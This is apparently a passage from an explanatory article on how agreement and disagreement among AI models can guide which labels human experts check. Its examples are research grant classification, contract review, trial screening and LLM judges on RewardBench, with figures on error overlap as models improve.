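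Conversely, some answers are worth checking even when every model agrees. One description, the single word "Education", covers 45,082 grants worth $13.9 billion. Every model and every human reader labeled it "not research", so a router would never have sent it to an expert. But if that label were wrong, correcting it would roughly double Koomullil's $13.5 billion estimate of total research funding.

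When the models agree on a contract, their answer is wrong 3.4% of the time, and the lawyer corrects 90% of the mistakes she sees. Her $20 check pays for itself if a mistake would cost more than about $650. She should therefore check a contract that would cost $5,000 if misread, even when both models agree. A disagreement over a $10 subscription can stay unresolved.

Koomullil also tested ways to allocate 100 human labels. Sampling descriptions by both the money involved and the predicted chance of error made the error in the estimated total 42% lower than sampling by money alone. The improvement was 9% to 36% when a single reader's label or the readers' majority label was used as the standard, and it nearly disappeared under one setting of the prediction model. Each label also took the work of three readers but was counted as one.

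The kind of mistake matters as well. Ren and colleagues tested panels of five copies of one model, each with different instructions, on about 2,240 lung cancer trials, of which 213 were eligible. The DeepSeek panel sent 150 trials to a reviewer and got about 18 wrong, while the Gemini 3 Flash panel sent 44 and got about 60 wrong. But around 16 of DeepSeek's errors were eligible trials that it missed, whereas Gemini missed about one and wrongly included the others. Gemini's errors may therefore be better for a review, because reading an ineligible trial wastes a researcher's time, but missing an eligible one can change the conclusion.

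### Better models

As models improve, they disagree less often, but the mistakes that remain may overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured this on RewardBench, a standard set of tests in which a model judges which of two responses is better. Five small open models averaged 66% accuracy, and the correlation between their errors was 0.20. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92%, with a correlation of 0.56. Together, these three stronger models provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

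Gorbett and colleagues' formula for shared errors converts these figures into estimates for a typical pair of judges. Because the judges choose between only two responses, any two who are both wrong have picked the same one.

| Judges and task | Accuracy | Disagreement rate (d) | Share of mistakes exposed (s) | Shared mistakes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models, RewardBench | 66% | 36% | 53% | 160 |
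| Stronger models, RewardBench | 92% | 6% | 40% | 48 |
| Stronger models, PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 16% | 28% | 208 |

On RewardBench, sending only the disagreements to experts compares better with full review when the models are stronger. Disagreement exposes a smaller share of stronger models' mistakes, but experts have to read far fewer items to find them. Reviewing the disagreements would find mistakes about six times as often as random checks, up from 1.5 times for the small models. But the gain over no review is smaller, because disagreement exposes 32 mistakes per 1,000 items for a stronger model, compared with 180 for a small one.

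The last row shows the same three strong models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons about safety. They disagree more often than on RewardBench, but their disagreements expose a smaller share of their mistakes. The argument implies this pattern for harder judgements, and the pattern is clearer here than in the brain-imaging papers. Some of the mistakes may not be real ones, because people can reasonably differ about which response is better.

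Better models therefore won't necessarily leave experts with fewer disagreements to settle. If a company replaces its models with better ones and gives them the same contracts, its lawyer will probably see fewer disagreements. But if the company also starts asking the models which contracts are unfair to its suppliers, she may see more, and the old test of how far to trust the models when they agree will no longer apply.
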